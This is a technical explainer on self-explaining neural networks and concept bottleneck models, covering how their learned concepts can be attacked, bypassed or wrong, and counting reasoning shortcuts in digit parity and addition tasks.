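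where $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the label loss, $\hat x$ is the rebuilt input and $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the reconstruction loss. The formula has no separate term for sparsity. The paper's appendix calls $\xi$ the sparsity strength and sets it to $2 \times 10^{-5}$, so the sparsity penalty is probably part of $\mathcal{L}_h$. *C-SENN* (2022), a later variant of the model, restates the loss with label, reconstruction and stability terms and doesn't list sparsity at all.

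This loss does not enforce grounding. Instead, the user gets prototypes for each concept, which are the few data examples where it has its highest values. In a SENN trained on MNIST digits with a handful of concepts, the prototypes of the third concept were mostly sevens with a strong diagonal stroke. This concept counted heavily in favour of the predicted label for two test digits that both had such a stroke. The prototypes of the fourth concept were mostly stylised twos, and that concept counted against the predicted label for one of the two digits.

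Prototypes can also help a user understand a mistake. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, a SENN classified a deer as a ship. The network's concepts mostly represented dominant colours and patterns such as stripes, and the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer".

The user still has to guess what the prototypes have in common. A row of slanted sevens could mean "seven", "diagonal stroke" or "written in a hurry", and it shows only what the concept's highest values look like, not what a middling value means. Prototypes would probably expose the parity reader, though, because the top examples for "1" would include threes, sevens and nines. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave two alternatives for later work: generating an artificial image that activates only one concept, and displaying the filters the extractor has learned.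 *Q-SENN* (2023), another successor, notes that matching learned features to human concepts by hand is laborious.

### The original experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the model on MNIST, several small tabular datasets from the UCI repository, and COMPAS, a dataset of defendants' demographic features and the scores a commercial program gave them for their risk of reoffending. They used the raw inputs as concepts for the UCI and COMPAS data, so only the image models learned their concepts.

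The SENN was about as accurate as ordinary models. On MNIST, it reached 99.11% accuracy without the stability term and 98.7% with that term at the largest weight tested, $\lambda = 1$. On COMPAS, it reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. On CIFAR10, it reached 78.56%, which the original paper describes as on par for a model of its size. However, *Q-SENN* finds that the original SENN lacked accuracy and did not carry over to complex datasets beyond MNIST.

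The faithfulness test checks whether the relevance scores reflect how much each input or concept matters. The researchers removed one input or concept at a time, measured how far the probability of the predicted label dropped, and computed the correlation between the drops and the scores. On the UCI data, they compared SENN with LIME and SHAP, two popular post-hoc methods that estimate the importance of inputs by running a model on altered versions of an example. They also ran the test on MNIST with learned concepts. They reported the correlations only in charts.

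The faithfulness test removes a concept from a SENN by setting its score $\theta_i$ to zero. This is cleaner than blacking out pixels, which can produce an image unlike any in the training data. But it also makes the test easier to pass, because removing a concept lowers the output by exactly $\theta_i h_i$. The correlation between the scores and these drops is imperfect mainly because the concept values $h_i$ differ. The test confirms that the model uses its concepts as the explanation describes, but a meaningless concept could pass it equally well.

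The stability test looks for the worst case near each example. For an input $x$, it searches the surrounding inputs $x'$ for the largest value of

$$\frac{\lVert \theta(x') - \theta(x) \rVert}{\lVert h(x') - h(x) \rVert}$$

For methods that explain raw inputs, the method's importance values replace $\theta$ and the inputs replace $h$. SENN did substantially better than every other method on this measure. In one example with an ordinary image classifier, a little random noise changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed the post-hoc explanations.

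The search for worst cases was, if anything, more thorough for SENN, because it could follow SENN's gradients but was limited to 40 trial inputs for LIME and 200 for the other methods. The worst cases for those methods may therefore be worse than reported. With learned concepts, however, the measure is biased in SENN's favour. It divides by the change in the concepts, so an extractor with unstable concepts makes the ratio smaller and the explanation look more stable. This does not affect the UCI and COMPAS results, where the concepts are the inputs themselves.

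Without the stability term, a SENN's explanations of slightly altered copies of the same digit varied and sometimes contradicted each other. Adding the term with a small weight of $\lambda = 2 \times 10^{-4}$ made them much more consistent. On COMPAS, the model trained with the term explained its predictions in much the same way for two people whose records differed only in whether they were African American. Larger weights generally lowered accuracy somewhat, but the term often improved accuracy slightly, perhaps because it also discouraged overfitting.

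### Changing the concepts without changing the label

The stability term does not require the extractor to be stable. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* with an adversarial attack, which searches for a small change to an image that has a chosen effect on a network. They used the original code to train a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST. They then adjusted the pixels of an image of a 9 until its concept values resembled those of a 2, with a penalty for changing the predicted label.

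The altered image still looked like a 9 and the model still classified it as a 9, but its concept values were close to those of a 2. A user would therefore see the explanation for a 2 next to the label 9.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack across the test set. For each image, they tried to imitate 100 randomly chosen images and kept the closest match that showed a different digit. The altered images were closer to an image of another digit than unaltered images typically were to the most similar image of their own digit.

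The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is almost a third of the range, so a person could probably see the difference. Random noise of the same size would be much less likely to have this effect. Even so, the model should not assign the concepts of a 2 to an image that any reader would call a 9.

The relevance scores hardly changed during the attack. This surprised Zheng and colleagues, who had expected the scoring network to respond as it would to a 2, and they did not explain it. One possible explanation is that the label depends largely on the scores, in which case scores that fit a 9 would produce the label 9 with almost any concepts. But the attack also penalised changes to the label, so it may have favoured alterations that barely changed the scores.

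PrototypeDL, which explains an image by its distances to 15 learned prototype images, has the same weakness. It uses the same weights for every input, so it scores a perfect zero on the stability measure. Before the attack, one image of a 2 was at a distance of 0.23 from a prototype for 2. After the attack, that distance was 1.29 and the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94, but the network still labeled the image a 2. A network can therefore have a perfect stability score even when a small change to the image makes its explanation wrong.

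Zheng and colleagues suggest two remedies: training the extractor on attacked images and adding a stability condition that compares the concepts with the pixels. Alvarez-Melis gave them the SENN code, but he and Jaakkola do not appear to have published a reply.

Later models have changed the SENN form in different ways. *C-SENN* adds contrastive learning, which generally trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, so this change at least concerns the concept extractor. *Q-SENN* restricts the final layer to a few connections, with weights from a small set of values. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* drops the concept extractor and scores the raw inputs, partly on the grounds that learned concepts are "often dubious". Ji and colleagues note that several later models follow the SENN framework without its gradient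 constraint. That constraint is the stability term, which was supposed to make the scores readable, so a model described as a SENN may lack it.

### The reduced version in the 2025 comparison

The self-explaining neural network (SENN) that Bortolotti and colleagues tested has three parts, according to the February 2025 version of their paper: an extractor that outputs a probability for each concept value, a network that assigns scores to those values, and a decoder. The model multiplies the probabilities by the scores and sums the products to make its prediction. The training objective rewards correct labels and accurate reconstruction, the latter with a weight of 0.1 in the digit experiments.

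Bortolotti and colleagues dropped the stability term because it requires Jacobians, which they say made training infeasible in time and computing resources. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did train with the term on single MNIST digits, so the obstacle on the digit tasks was probably the total computation needed for a large comparison. Bortolotti and colleagues averaged their results over five runs and searched over many training settings. The computation would also rise steeply for larger images. The colour images in their Clevr task have 49,152 pixel values, so a Jacobian for 40 concept outputs would have almost two million entries per image.

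They dropped the sparsity term because it conflicts with the concept quality they wanted to study. They do not elaborate, but the conflict is easy to see for digits. A model needs all ten values to tell ten digits apart, and penalizing it for using more of them could push it towards merging digits. The penalty would then partly cause the failure they wanted to measure.

These choices are reasonable for a study of concepts, but they limit what the results can show about SENN. Without the stability term, the model no longer meets its inventors' definition of a self-explaining model, and they say its scores are no easier to interpret than the internals of any other network. Ji and colleagues likewise warn that a separate structure for scoring features does not guarantee meaningful scores unless something constrains them. The comparison tested the SENN architecture with a reconstruction penalty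 but without the stability term. If its concepts are wrong, that is evidence about unconstrained relevance scores, and the full model might do better or worse.

### Getting the label from the scores alone

The main danger of unconstrained scores is that the model can ignore its concepts. Suppose a SENN has to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, and its extractor outputs 0.5 for both concepts whatever the images show. The scoring network works out the parity by itself and outputs +6 for both concepts if the sum is odd and −6 if it is even. The logit for "odd" is then

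$$0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 6 = 6 \quad \text{or} \quad 0.5 \times (-6) + 0.5 \times (-6) = -6$$

The sigmoid turns these into probabilities of 0.9975 and 0.0025, so the model gets every label right with high confidence. A user sees two concepts at 0.5, each with a strong relevance score, and learns nothing about the digits. Prototypes don't help either, because every image gives the concepts the same value, so the choice of prototypes is arbitrary. A CBNM could not get every label right with these concepts, since its head receives only the concept values and would give every pair the same label.

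The original design makes this bypass fairly easy. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola put most of the model's capacity into the scoring network so that the model would also work when the concepts are just raw inputs. In their CIFAR10 model, the concept extractor has two convolutional layers followed by one other layer, while the scoring network has five convolutional layers followed by three others.

The reconstruction penalty discourages constant concepts. If both concepts are always 0.5, the decoder receives the same input and returns the same image every time, so the reconstruction error is high. But concepts can satisfy the penalty by carrying any information that helps reconstruct the image, even if the label doesn't depend on that information. For example, the concepts could record the slant and thickness of the handwriting while the scores continue to supply the parity.

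The bypass is even simpler when the concept values are probabilities, as in the 2025 version. The probabilities for one digit add up to 1, so if the scoring network gives all ten values the same score, the digit contributes exactly that score to the logit. If every value of both digits gets a score of +3, the logit is 6, whether the extractor has read the digits perfectly or guessed at random. The reconstruction penalty has no effect on this solution, but an attentive user could spot it because a 7 and a 2 would have the same relevance.

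In the same paper's mitigation experiments, the decoder also receives style variables, which are extra numbers for features the concepts don't cover, such as handwriting. If the SENN's decoder receives them too, they could carry much of the information needed to rebuild the image, and the penalty would constrain the concepts even less.

The stability condition, as defined, rules out the bypass with constant concepts. If the concepts never change, the scores near each image must not change either. Any image can be turned into any other by many tiny steps, so the scores would have to be the same everywhere and could not be +6 for some images and −6 for others. The penalty is weaker than the condition because training evaluates it only at the training images. It is zero if the scoring network outputs a constant +6 around every training image with an odd sum and a constant −6 around every one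 with an even sum, and switches between them only where there are no training images. Such abrupt switches may be hard to learn in practice, so the penalty probably discourages the bypass without excluding it.

The sparsity penalty gives little protection. It usually grows with the size of the concept values, so constant values of 0.5 would incur some penalty. The model can avoid most of it by lowering both concepts to 0.005 and raising the scores to 600, without changing the products or the label.

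A model that can take this route will not necessarily take it. On the digit tasks, the SENN of Bortolotti and colleagues showed almost no concept collapse, so its concepts were not constant. However, measuring collapse cannot establish whether the model's labels depended on those concepts.

### Why there is no single rule to inspect

A CBNM's head is a fixed rule from concepts to labels, which a user can compare with the true rule. A SENN has no such rule because its output also depends on scores computed from the image. In the example above, both concept values are 0.5 for every pair, but the label is "odd" for some pairs and "even" for others, so it cannot be a function of the concepts alone.

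The problem can occur even when the concepts are useful. A SENN could recognize every digit correctly and still output 7 for a 3 and a 4 in one person's handwriting and 8 for the same digits in another person's. Each explanation would be correct for its own case, and the user would find the inconsistency only by comparing them. Averaging the scores over many images can make the problem worse. In the bypass, the scores of +6 and −6 average to zero if half the sums are odd, which suggests that neither concept matters.

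Corrections also become harder to predict. If a user raises the first concept in the bypass from 0.5 to 1 and the scores stay the same, the logit goes from 6 to 9 for an odd pair and from −6 to −9 for an even one, so the same correction makes "odd" more likely in one case and less likely in the other. With the stability term, a user could expect a correction to have similar effects on similar images, but not on images that differ more.

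The 2025 comparison judges a learned inference layer by feeding it the true concepts and checking the resulting labels. This makes sense for a CBNM, but a SENN also needs relevance scores. Bortolotti and colleagues do not specify where these come from, so their figures for SENN's inference layer are hard to interpret. They acknowledge that SENN falls outside the assumptions of their theory and include it to see how far their conclusions extend. SENN's concepts turned out differently from those of the other models, which they suggested was likely due to the higher capacity of its inference layer.

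## Counting the wrong solutions that give right labels

Unlike a SENN, a CBNM applies the same rule to every image, so two tables are enough to describe a trained CBNM. The first maps true concepts to learned concepts, and the second maps learned concepts to labels. For a small task, one can go through every pair of tables, keep those that give the right labels, and count how many of these have the wrong concepts or the wrong rule.

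### The maps α and β

Bortolotti and colleagues assume that each example starts from its true concepts $g$, such as the digits 7 and 2. The image $x$ depends on $g$ and on incidental features such as handwriting, while the label depends on $g$ alone. The extractor $f$ turns the image into probabilities over learned concept values $c$. The map $\alpha$ skips the image and goes straight from true to learned concepts:

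$$\alpha(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*(X \mid g)}\,[f(x)]$$

The map $\alpha$ gives the extractor's average output over all images of the same digits. For the parity reader, $\alpha(7,2)$ is $(1,0)$. If an extractor reads half of all 7s as 1s, its $\alpha$ splits the probability for a 7 evenly between 7 and 1. An extractor that gives 7 and 1 equal probability on every image of a 7 has the same $\alpha$, so we can't tell from an $\alpha$ that splits probability what the extractor does with a particular image. We can tell if $\alpha$ is deterministic, meaning that it puts all the probability on one answer for each $g$.

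The map $\beta$ gives the inference layer's output when the extractor is certain of the concept values $c$. In a CBNM with a table of digit pairs, $\beta(7,2)$ is the softmax of the weights in the row for 7 and 2. The true rule $\beta^*$ maps $(7,2)$ to "odd". A deterministic $\beta$ gives one label a probability of 1. Softmax probabilities are always below 1, so training can bring a CBNM close to a deterministic map but can't make it exactly deterministic.

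A SENN has no single $\beta$, so the counts below don't apply to it.

### Two assumptions about the data

The theory requires the image to determine the true concepts, a condition Bortolotti and colleagues call extrapolability. A scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 violates it because no extractor could recover the right digit from the image.

It also requires that the true concepts determine the label. This assumption would fail if radiologists gave different grades to two knees with the same ten findings. The digit tasks satisfy it because the digits determine the sum and its parity.

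The researcher's choice of concepts partly determines whether the assumptions hold. Too few concepts make the label ambiguous, and the image may not show the correct values of arbitrary ones. Bortolotti and colleagues say a theory without these assumptions would be technically difficult, and cite an earlier result that shortcuts may be impossible to deal with if the concepts leave the label uncertain.

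Under both assumptions, a model that maximizes the likelihood assigns probability 1 to the correct label for every training example. The theory also assumes that the extractor can represent any function and that the learned concepts have the same possible values as the true ones. It describes which solutions are optimal but doesn't predict which of them gradient descent will find.

### Right up to a change of names

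Without concept labels, the learned values have no names, so it would be unreasonable to call a model wrong because its third value stands for the digit 8. The definition of intended semantics allows for this. A model has intended semantics if there is a reordering $P_\pi$ of the concepts and a reversible renaming $\psi$ of each concept's values such that

$$\alpha = \psi \circ P_\pi, \qquad \beta = \beta^* \circ P_\pi^{-1} \circ \psi^{-1}$$

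The first equation means that each learned concept corresponds to exactly one true concept and takes a different value for each value of that true concept. The second means that the inference layer undoes this renaming and then applies the true rule.

Suppose an extractor swaps 0 and 1 but reads the other digits correctly. Given a 0 and a 2, it outputs 1 and 2. The inference layer must still answer "even" because the true sum, 0 + 2, is even, although 1 + 2 is odd. If it also gives the right label for the true digits in every other pair, the model has intended semantics, and alignment can recover the usual names.

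A reasoning shortcut is a map $\alpha$ that differs from the identity even though $\beta^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)$ for every $g$ in the training data. The rule $\beta^*$ is fixed and correct here, so only $\alpha$ can be wrong. A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair $(\alpha, \beta)$ that has the highest possible likelihood but not the intended semantics.

A joint shortcut can combine wrong concepts with the right rule, as the parity reader does, or get both wrong. It can also combine the right concepts with a wrong rule, but only if the training data lack some combinations of concepts. If every pair of digits occurs in training and the extractor distinguishes them all, the training labels determine every cell of $\beta$.

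### The counting theorem

Bortolotti and colleagues count the deterministic joint shortcuts of a task by adding up all the deterministic pairs that give the right labels and subtracting those with intended semantics:

$$\sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} \mathbb{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big] \;-\; C[\mathcal{G}]$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $C[\mathcal{G}]$ is the number of intended pairs. For two digits with ten possible values each, this number is $2! \times 10! \times 10!$, because there are $10!$ ways to rename each digit's values and $2!$ ways to order the two concepts. If the same extractor processes both digits, they must share a renaming, which leaves $2 \times 10!$ pairs.

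If the rule is fixed at $\beta^*$, the sum runs over $\alpha$ alone, and the theorem subtracts 1 for the identity:

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big[\beta^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big] \;-\; 1$$

This is the number of ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues point out that the number doesn't depend on how a neuro-symbolic model implements the rule. Probabilistic and fuzzy logic treat uncertain concepts differently but agree when the concepts are certain, so replacing one with the other doesn't remove any deterministic shortcuts. Additional supervision can remove them, since concept labels exclude every $\alpha$ that contradicts them.

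### The parity task by hand

The following count is unpublished, but it requires little more than multiplication. Suppose the only digits are 0, 1 and 2, every pair occurs in training, and the same extractor reads both images.

The extractor must not give an even and an odd digit the same value. If 0 and 1 shared a value, the inference layer could not distinguish 0 + 0 from 0 + 1, and one of the two labels would be wrong. Any extractor that meets this condition allows correct labels, because its values still show whether each digit is odd. Of the 27 ways to assign three values to three digits, 12 meet the condition. Six give all three digits different values. The other six give 0 and 2 the same value, with three choices for that value and two for the value of 1.

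The table for $\beta$ has nine cells, one for each pair of learned values. An extractor that uses all three values reaches every cell, so the labels determine the whole table. An extractor that merges 0 and 2 uses only two values and reaches four cells. The other five can each hold either label without affecting any prediction, so there are $2^5 = 32$ possible tables. There are six extractors of each kind, so the total is $6 \times 1 + 6 \times 32 = 198$.

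The count matches the published figures only if it also includes models that swap the positions of the two digits' values, which doubles the total to 396. Twelve of these pairs have the intended semantics, one for each of the six renamings in each of the two orders, so the other 384 are joint shortcuts.

With the rule fixed, an extractor must either preserve whether each digit is odd or reverse it for all digits. There are four ways to preserve it, since 0 and 2 can each become 0 or 2 while 1 stays 1. There are two ways to reverse it, since 0 and 2 must both become 1 while 1 becomes 0 or 2. Doubling these six extractors gives 12, and removing the correct solution leaves 11 shortcuts.

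For the four digits 0 to 3, the extractor can use two, three or four values. To use three, it merges either the two even digits or the two odd ones.

| Values used | Extractors | Free cells in β | Pairs of extractor and table | Including swapped positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
| 3 | 48 | 7 | 6,144 | 12,288 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 48 |

The last row contains the 48 intended pairs. The first two rows add up to 110,592 joint shortcuts. With the rule fixed, there are 16 ways to preserve parity and 16 to reverse it. Doubling this total gives 64 solutions, 63 of which are shortcuts.

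The same method works for more digits. The next table compares its results with those Bortolotti and colleagues obtained from a counting program, which gives only approximate results for the harder cases.

| Number of digits | Rule fixed, by hand | Rule fixed, published | Rule learned, by hand | Rule learned, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 384 | 384 |
| 4 | 63 | 63 | 110,592 | 1.11 × 10⁵ |
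| 5 | 359 | 370 | 1.16 × 10⁸ | 1.16 × 10⁸ |
| 6 | 2,915 | 2,980 | 4.59 × 10¹¹ | 4.45 × 10¹¹ |
| 7 | 24,191 | 25,600 | 7.98 × 10¹⁵ | 8.08 × 10¹⁵ |
| 8 | 262,143 | 262,000 | 5.26 × 10²⁰ | 5.39 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 39,062,499 | – | 1.77 × 10³² | – |

The match shows that $N$, the number by which Bortolotti and colleagues list their results, is the number of digits. They write instead that the digits run from 0 to $N$, so $N = 3$ would mean four digits. Their main text likewise gives 64 shortcuts and about 100,000 joint shortcuts for the digits 0 to 4, but these figures are for the digits 0 to 3. The 64 seems to include the correct solution.

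### What the numbers depend on

Of the 110,592 joint shortcuts for four digits, 98,304 (89%) show complete collapse, using only two values. This count is high because each of just 24 different maps $\alpha$ is combined with 4,096 tables that differ only in cells the extractor never reaches. Two models with the same map give the same label for every image. A user could tell them apart only by correcting a concept by hand to a value that the extractor never outputs.

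If tables that agree on all reachable cells count as one, 120 joint shortcuts remain. Only 24 of them (20%) use two values, and the other 96 merge a single pair of digits. Bortolotti and colleagues also report this kind of count, which they call non-redundant, and their program's estimate for four digits is 127 ± 6.

The gap between fixed and learned rules also depends on which solutions count as shortcuts. For three digits with the rule fixed, four of the 12 solutions distinguish all the digits and differ only in whether they swap 0 with 2 or the first position with the second. All four would have intended semantics under the definition for learned rules. The fixed-rule count treats three of them as shortcuts, which is reasonable because a fixed rule already names the digits, so an extractor that outputs "2" for a 0 is wrong. Under the more lenient learned-rule definition, the fixed-rule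 shortcut counts would fall from 11 to 8 for three digits and from 63 to 48 for four. Having to learn the rule therefore has a slightly larger effect than the published comparison suggests.

The swapped positions matter less in practice, because a model that runs the same extractor on each image and keeps the results in order cannot swap them. Marconato and colleagues leave the swap out of a worked example in which the label is whether two binary digits differ. With a shared extractor, they find a single shortcut, which reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

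In the same example, an extractor that processes both digits together has 15 shortcuts. It can map any pair to any pair with the same label, so a label that $M$ pairs share multiplies the number of solutions by $M^M$. With three possible values per digit, five pairs have an even sum and four have an odd one. This gives $5^5 \times 4^4$, or 800,000, solutions with the rule fixed, compared with 12 when the extractor reads each digit separately. Bortolotti and colleagues write that all counts "grow proportionally" in this case, which understates the difference.

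Marconato and colleagues also describe a quick check, from earlier work, for tasks with a fixed rule and a shared extractor. It uses only pairs of identical digits. If the rule gives every such pair a different label, reducing the label error to zero also reduces the concept error to zero. Parity fails the check because the sum of two identical digits is always even. An extractor can get every label right while misreading every digit, for example by reading each digit as one higher and 9 as 0. The check is much easier than a full count, but it doesn't show how many shortcuts there are or which digits they merge.

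The choice of true concepts can change the result completely. Suppose a researcher takes the concepts behind the parity task to be "odd" and "even" for each image, instead of the ten digits. An extractor then has two possible values and must distinguish them, so it reaches all four cells of $\beta$. Every solution has intended semantics, so the task has no joint shortcuts and the parity reader is a correct model. Whether its concepts are wrong depends on whether anyone needs to know the digits. For someone who only wants the parity of the sum, they are arguably better.

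### Why a count is not a probability

The count of $1.77 \times 10^{32}$ joint shortcuts would mean that a CBNM has practically no chance of learning to read digits only if training drew a random deterministic extractor and a random table, and repeated this until all the labels were right. Each pair that gives the right labels would then be equally likely. A model would have intended semantics about once in 2,300 attempts with four digits, and essentially never with ten.

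The solution gradient descent finds depends on which solutions are easy to reach from the starting weights, rather than being drawn at random. Merging 1 with 7 and merging 0 with 4 count equally, although the first is probably easier to learn because the digits look more alike. The count also leaves out how many settings of the extractor's weights produce each $\alpha$, and how extra terms in the training objective, such as the entropy term, affect the search.

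A positive count therefore means only that a model can predict every label correctly with the wrong concepts or rule. Marconato and colleagues likewise note that ordinary shortcuts can occur but do not have to. They add that many published experiments have found such shortcuts, but that it is hard to tell how common they are in real applications. A count of zero is more informative because, if the inference layer meets one further condition, it rules out uncertain shortcuts as well as deterministic ones.

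Bortolotti and colleagues use simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions when several fit the data, to explain which solutions training favours. The parity reader is simple because it needs to tell only two groups of digits apart, and its inference layer needs only four cells of the table. They report that models trained on parity often merged digits, which they say "strongly hints" at simplicity bias.

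However, merging alone is weak evidence for it. In the parity task with all pairs present, every deterministic joint shortcut merges some digits, because a solution that keeps them all apart has intended semantics. A model that picked a joint shortcut at random would therefore merge digits too. The number of values the model uses is more informative. If unused cells are ignored, a randomly chosen solution for ten digits uses about seven values on average, and about one in nine million uses two. If unused cells count, the average falls to about three, and 8% of solutions use two.

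A solution chosen at random from the 39 million with the true rule would use 6.7 of the ten values on average. DeepProbLog's collapse score in the 2025 comparison corresponds to about 6.4, so random choice could explain its merging of values. But two neuro-symbolic models that learn their rule as a truth table used only two values in almost every run. Random choice would rarely produce that under either way of counting, so something in their training favours using very few values.

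Simplicity bias is a plausible explanation for that, but Bortolotti and colleagues did not test it separately. Another possible cause is that a two-value extractor gives right labels with any table that has four correct cells, whereas a ten-value extractor needs all hundred to be correct. This could make the two-value solution much easier to find early in training, when the table is still mostly random, even if networks had no general preference for simple concepts. To separate the explanations, one could start training from a correct table, leave it trainable, and see whether the extractor still merges as many digits.

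## Adding two digits, a task without shortcuts

In MNIST-Add, the label is the sum of the two digits rather than the sum's parity. Bortolotti and colleagues use this task as a sanity check because no joint reasoning shortcut can get every sum right. If a model still learns the wrong digits, the cause must be the inference layer or the training, not the labels.

### The set-up of the digit experiments

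The addition and parity tasks each have 42,000 pairs of images for training, 12,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing. For addition, all 100 pairs of digits occur in all three sets. Each model runs a single extractor on the two images separately. Training lasts about 50 passes through the data, with early stopping based on the label score on the validation set, so early stopping can't favour models with better concepts. The results are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

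Besides CBNM, SENN and DeepProbLog, the comparison includes three systems that learn the rule as a truth table. Deep Symbolic Learning (DSL) picks the most likely value for each digit and looks up the label for that pair. DPL\* is a variant of DSL that uses probabilistic logic instead of fuzzy logic. bears\* trains one such model, freezes its table and trains more extractors with that table to estimate how uncertain its concepts are.

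### Four scores

The label score is an F1 score. For each of the 19 possible sums, it combines precision $P$, the share of the model's predictions of that sum that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of pairs with that sum that the model recognises:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The average weights all 19 sums equally, although ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and only one adds up to 0.

The concept score is the F1 for the digits, but an unsupervised model's values have no names, so Bortolotti and colleagues first match them to the digits. They compute the correlation between each true digit and each learned value on the test data, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. An extractor that outputs 8 for every 3 and 3 for every 8 therefore gets a perfect score.

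Collapse is the fraction of possible values that the extractor never outputs on the test set. If there are $m$ possible values and the extractor outputs $p$ of them at least once, collapse is $1 - p/m$. The parity reader uses two of ten values, so its collapse is 0.8. A value counts as used even if the extractor predicts it only once, so low collapse is weak evidence that the concepts are right. For example, an extractor that guessed digits at random would have a collapse of zero.

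The fourth score tests the rule. Bortolotti and colleagues take each of the hundred pairs of true digits and use the matching to translate the digits into the model's own values. They then feed these values to the inference layer with full certainty and compute the F1 of the resulting sums. This score depends on the matching, so it is hard to interpret when the concepts are poor. It also tests the layer only on inputs that are certain, whereas a CBNM's head normally receives probabilities.

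### Why merging two digits fails

Bortolotti and colleagues state that addition has no joint shortcuts but omit the short argument for it. If an extractor gives two different digits $a$ and $b$ the same value, then the pairs $(a,0)$ and $(b,0)$ reach the same cell of the table. That cell can hold only one label, but the sums are $a$ and $b$, so the label must be wrong for at least one pair.

The extractor must therefore give each of the ten digits a different value. It then reaches all hundred cells, and the training labels determine every one. The only remaining solutions are the $10!$ (about 3.6 million) ways to rename the digits. All of them have the intended semantics, meaning that they match the true digits and rule up to a change of names.

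Merging two digits also lowers accuracy a lot. For each of the eight other digits, the model gets at least one pair wrong when a merged digit comes first and at least one when it comes second, which makes at least 16 errors. It also gets at least two of the four pairs made up only of merged digits wrong. If the extractor merges two digits and is certain of its values, the model can therefore get at most 82 of the 100 sums right.

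One of the CBNMs that Bortolotti and colleagues trained renamed the digits harmlessly. Before alignment, its table gives 8 for the learned value 0 paired with itself, 6 for 1 and 12 for 2, so these values must stand for the digits 4, 3 and 6. A user could decode the whole diagonal this way and so name all ten concepts without any labelled digits. This doesn't work for parity, because every entry on the diagonal is "even".

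The task has no shortcuts only when the extractor processes each digit separately and the data are complete. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024), the source of the data generator and the collapse score, describes how addition can go wrong. A model that processes both images together can replace any pair of digits with another pair that has the same sum, such as reading a 3 and a 1 as a 1 and a 3. This gives about $5 \times 10^{78}$ solutions even if the rule is fixed. Processing the digits separately removes all but the correct one.

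The other danger is that the training set lacks some pairs of digits. Covering every sum from 0 to 18 is not always enough, although the 2024 paper suggests it is. Suppose 2 and 5 occur only with each other, while pairs of other digits supply the remaining sums. An extractor can then read 2 as 3 and 5 as 4 without getting any training label wrong. The 2025 experiment avoids this problem because its training set contains every pair.

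### The identifiability theorem

The argument above covers only extractors that assign each digit a single value with probability 1. An extractor that outputs a mixture, such as 60% for one digit and 40% for another, could in principle still lead to the right labels. The identifiability theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues gives conditions under which this can't happen. As before, it assumes that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. If there are no deterministic joint shortcuts, then every maximum-likelihood model whose inference layer satisfies a condition called extremality has the intended semantics.

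Let $\omega$ be the inference layer as a function of concept probabilities, and let $c$ and $c'$ be two complete sets of concept values, such as two pairs of digits, for which the layer's most likely labels differ. Extremality requires that for every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$\max_y\, \omega\big(\lambda c + (1-\lambda) c'\big)_y \;<\; \max\Big(\max_y \omega(c)_y,\ \max_y \omega(c')_y\Big)$$

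If the extractor splits probability between two pairs of digits with different sums, the probability of the most likely sum must be lower than it would be for at least one of the pairs alone.

The proof considers a map $\alpha$ that mixes two deterministic maps, one leading to the right labels and one leading to a wrong label for some digits. An extractor can produce this mixture in two ways. It can follow the first map on some images of those digits and the second on others, which makes some of its labels wrong. It can also divide its probability between the two maps on a single image, in which case extremality keeps the probability of every label below 1. Neither extractor reaches the maximum likelihood, which requires probability 1 for every correct label.

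Bortolotti and colleagues stated extremality with "less than or equal to" in the February 2025 version and changed this to "less than" in the conference version. An inference layer that rounds 60% and 40% to 100% and 0% would satisfy the weaker, earlier condition, because an uncertain input gives the same label probability as a certain one. With such a layer, an extractor could give uncertain predictions on every image and still reach the maximum likelihood.

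The theorem does not show how to tell whether a task has shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies whether a given set of constraints admits shortcuts and how much computation it takes to decide this.

### Extremality and the softmax head

DeepProbLog always satisfies extremality. Its label probabilities are weighted averages of the labels for each pair of digits, so if the weight is split between a pair that adds up to 6 and one that adds up to 8, the probability is split between 6 and 8. A CBNM averages the weights before it applies softmax, so a third sum can get the highest probability.

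For example, suppose a head's weights for the sums 6, 7 and 8 are 4, 3.9 and 0 for one pair of digits and 0, 3.9 and 4 for another. If these were the only sums, the first pair would give 6 a probability of 0.52, and the second would give 8 the same probability. An even mixture of the two pairs has weights of 2, 3.9 and 2, which give 7 a probability of 0.77, so training with this head rewards an extractor for being unsure about the digits.

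Bortolotti and colleagues prove extremality for CBNM heads that meet two conditions on their weights, for some number $M$ greater than the number of labels minus one:

- For each pair of digits, the largest weight exceeds every other weight by at least $\log M$.
- The other weights differ from one another by at most $\log M$.

With 19 sums, $\log M$ must be greater than $\log 18$, or about 2.9. In the example, the two largest weights differ by only 0.1, while the two smallest differ by 3.9. When both conditions hold, a third sum can't overtake the favourite of the pair with the larger share of the mixture, because that sum is at least $\log M$ behind the favourite in one row of the table and at most $\log M$ ahead in the other, and the first row counts for more.

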